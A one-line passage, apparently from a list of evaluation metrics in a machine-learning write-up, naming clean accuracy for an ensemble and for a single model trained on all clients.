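- Clean accuracy, both for the ensemble and for a single model trained on all clients with the same method.
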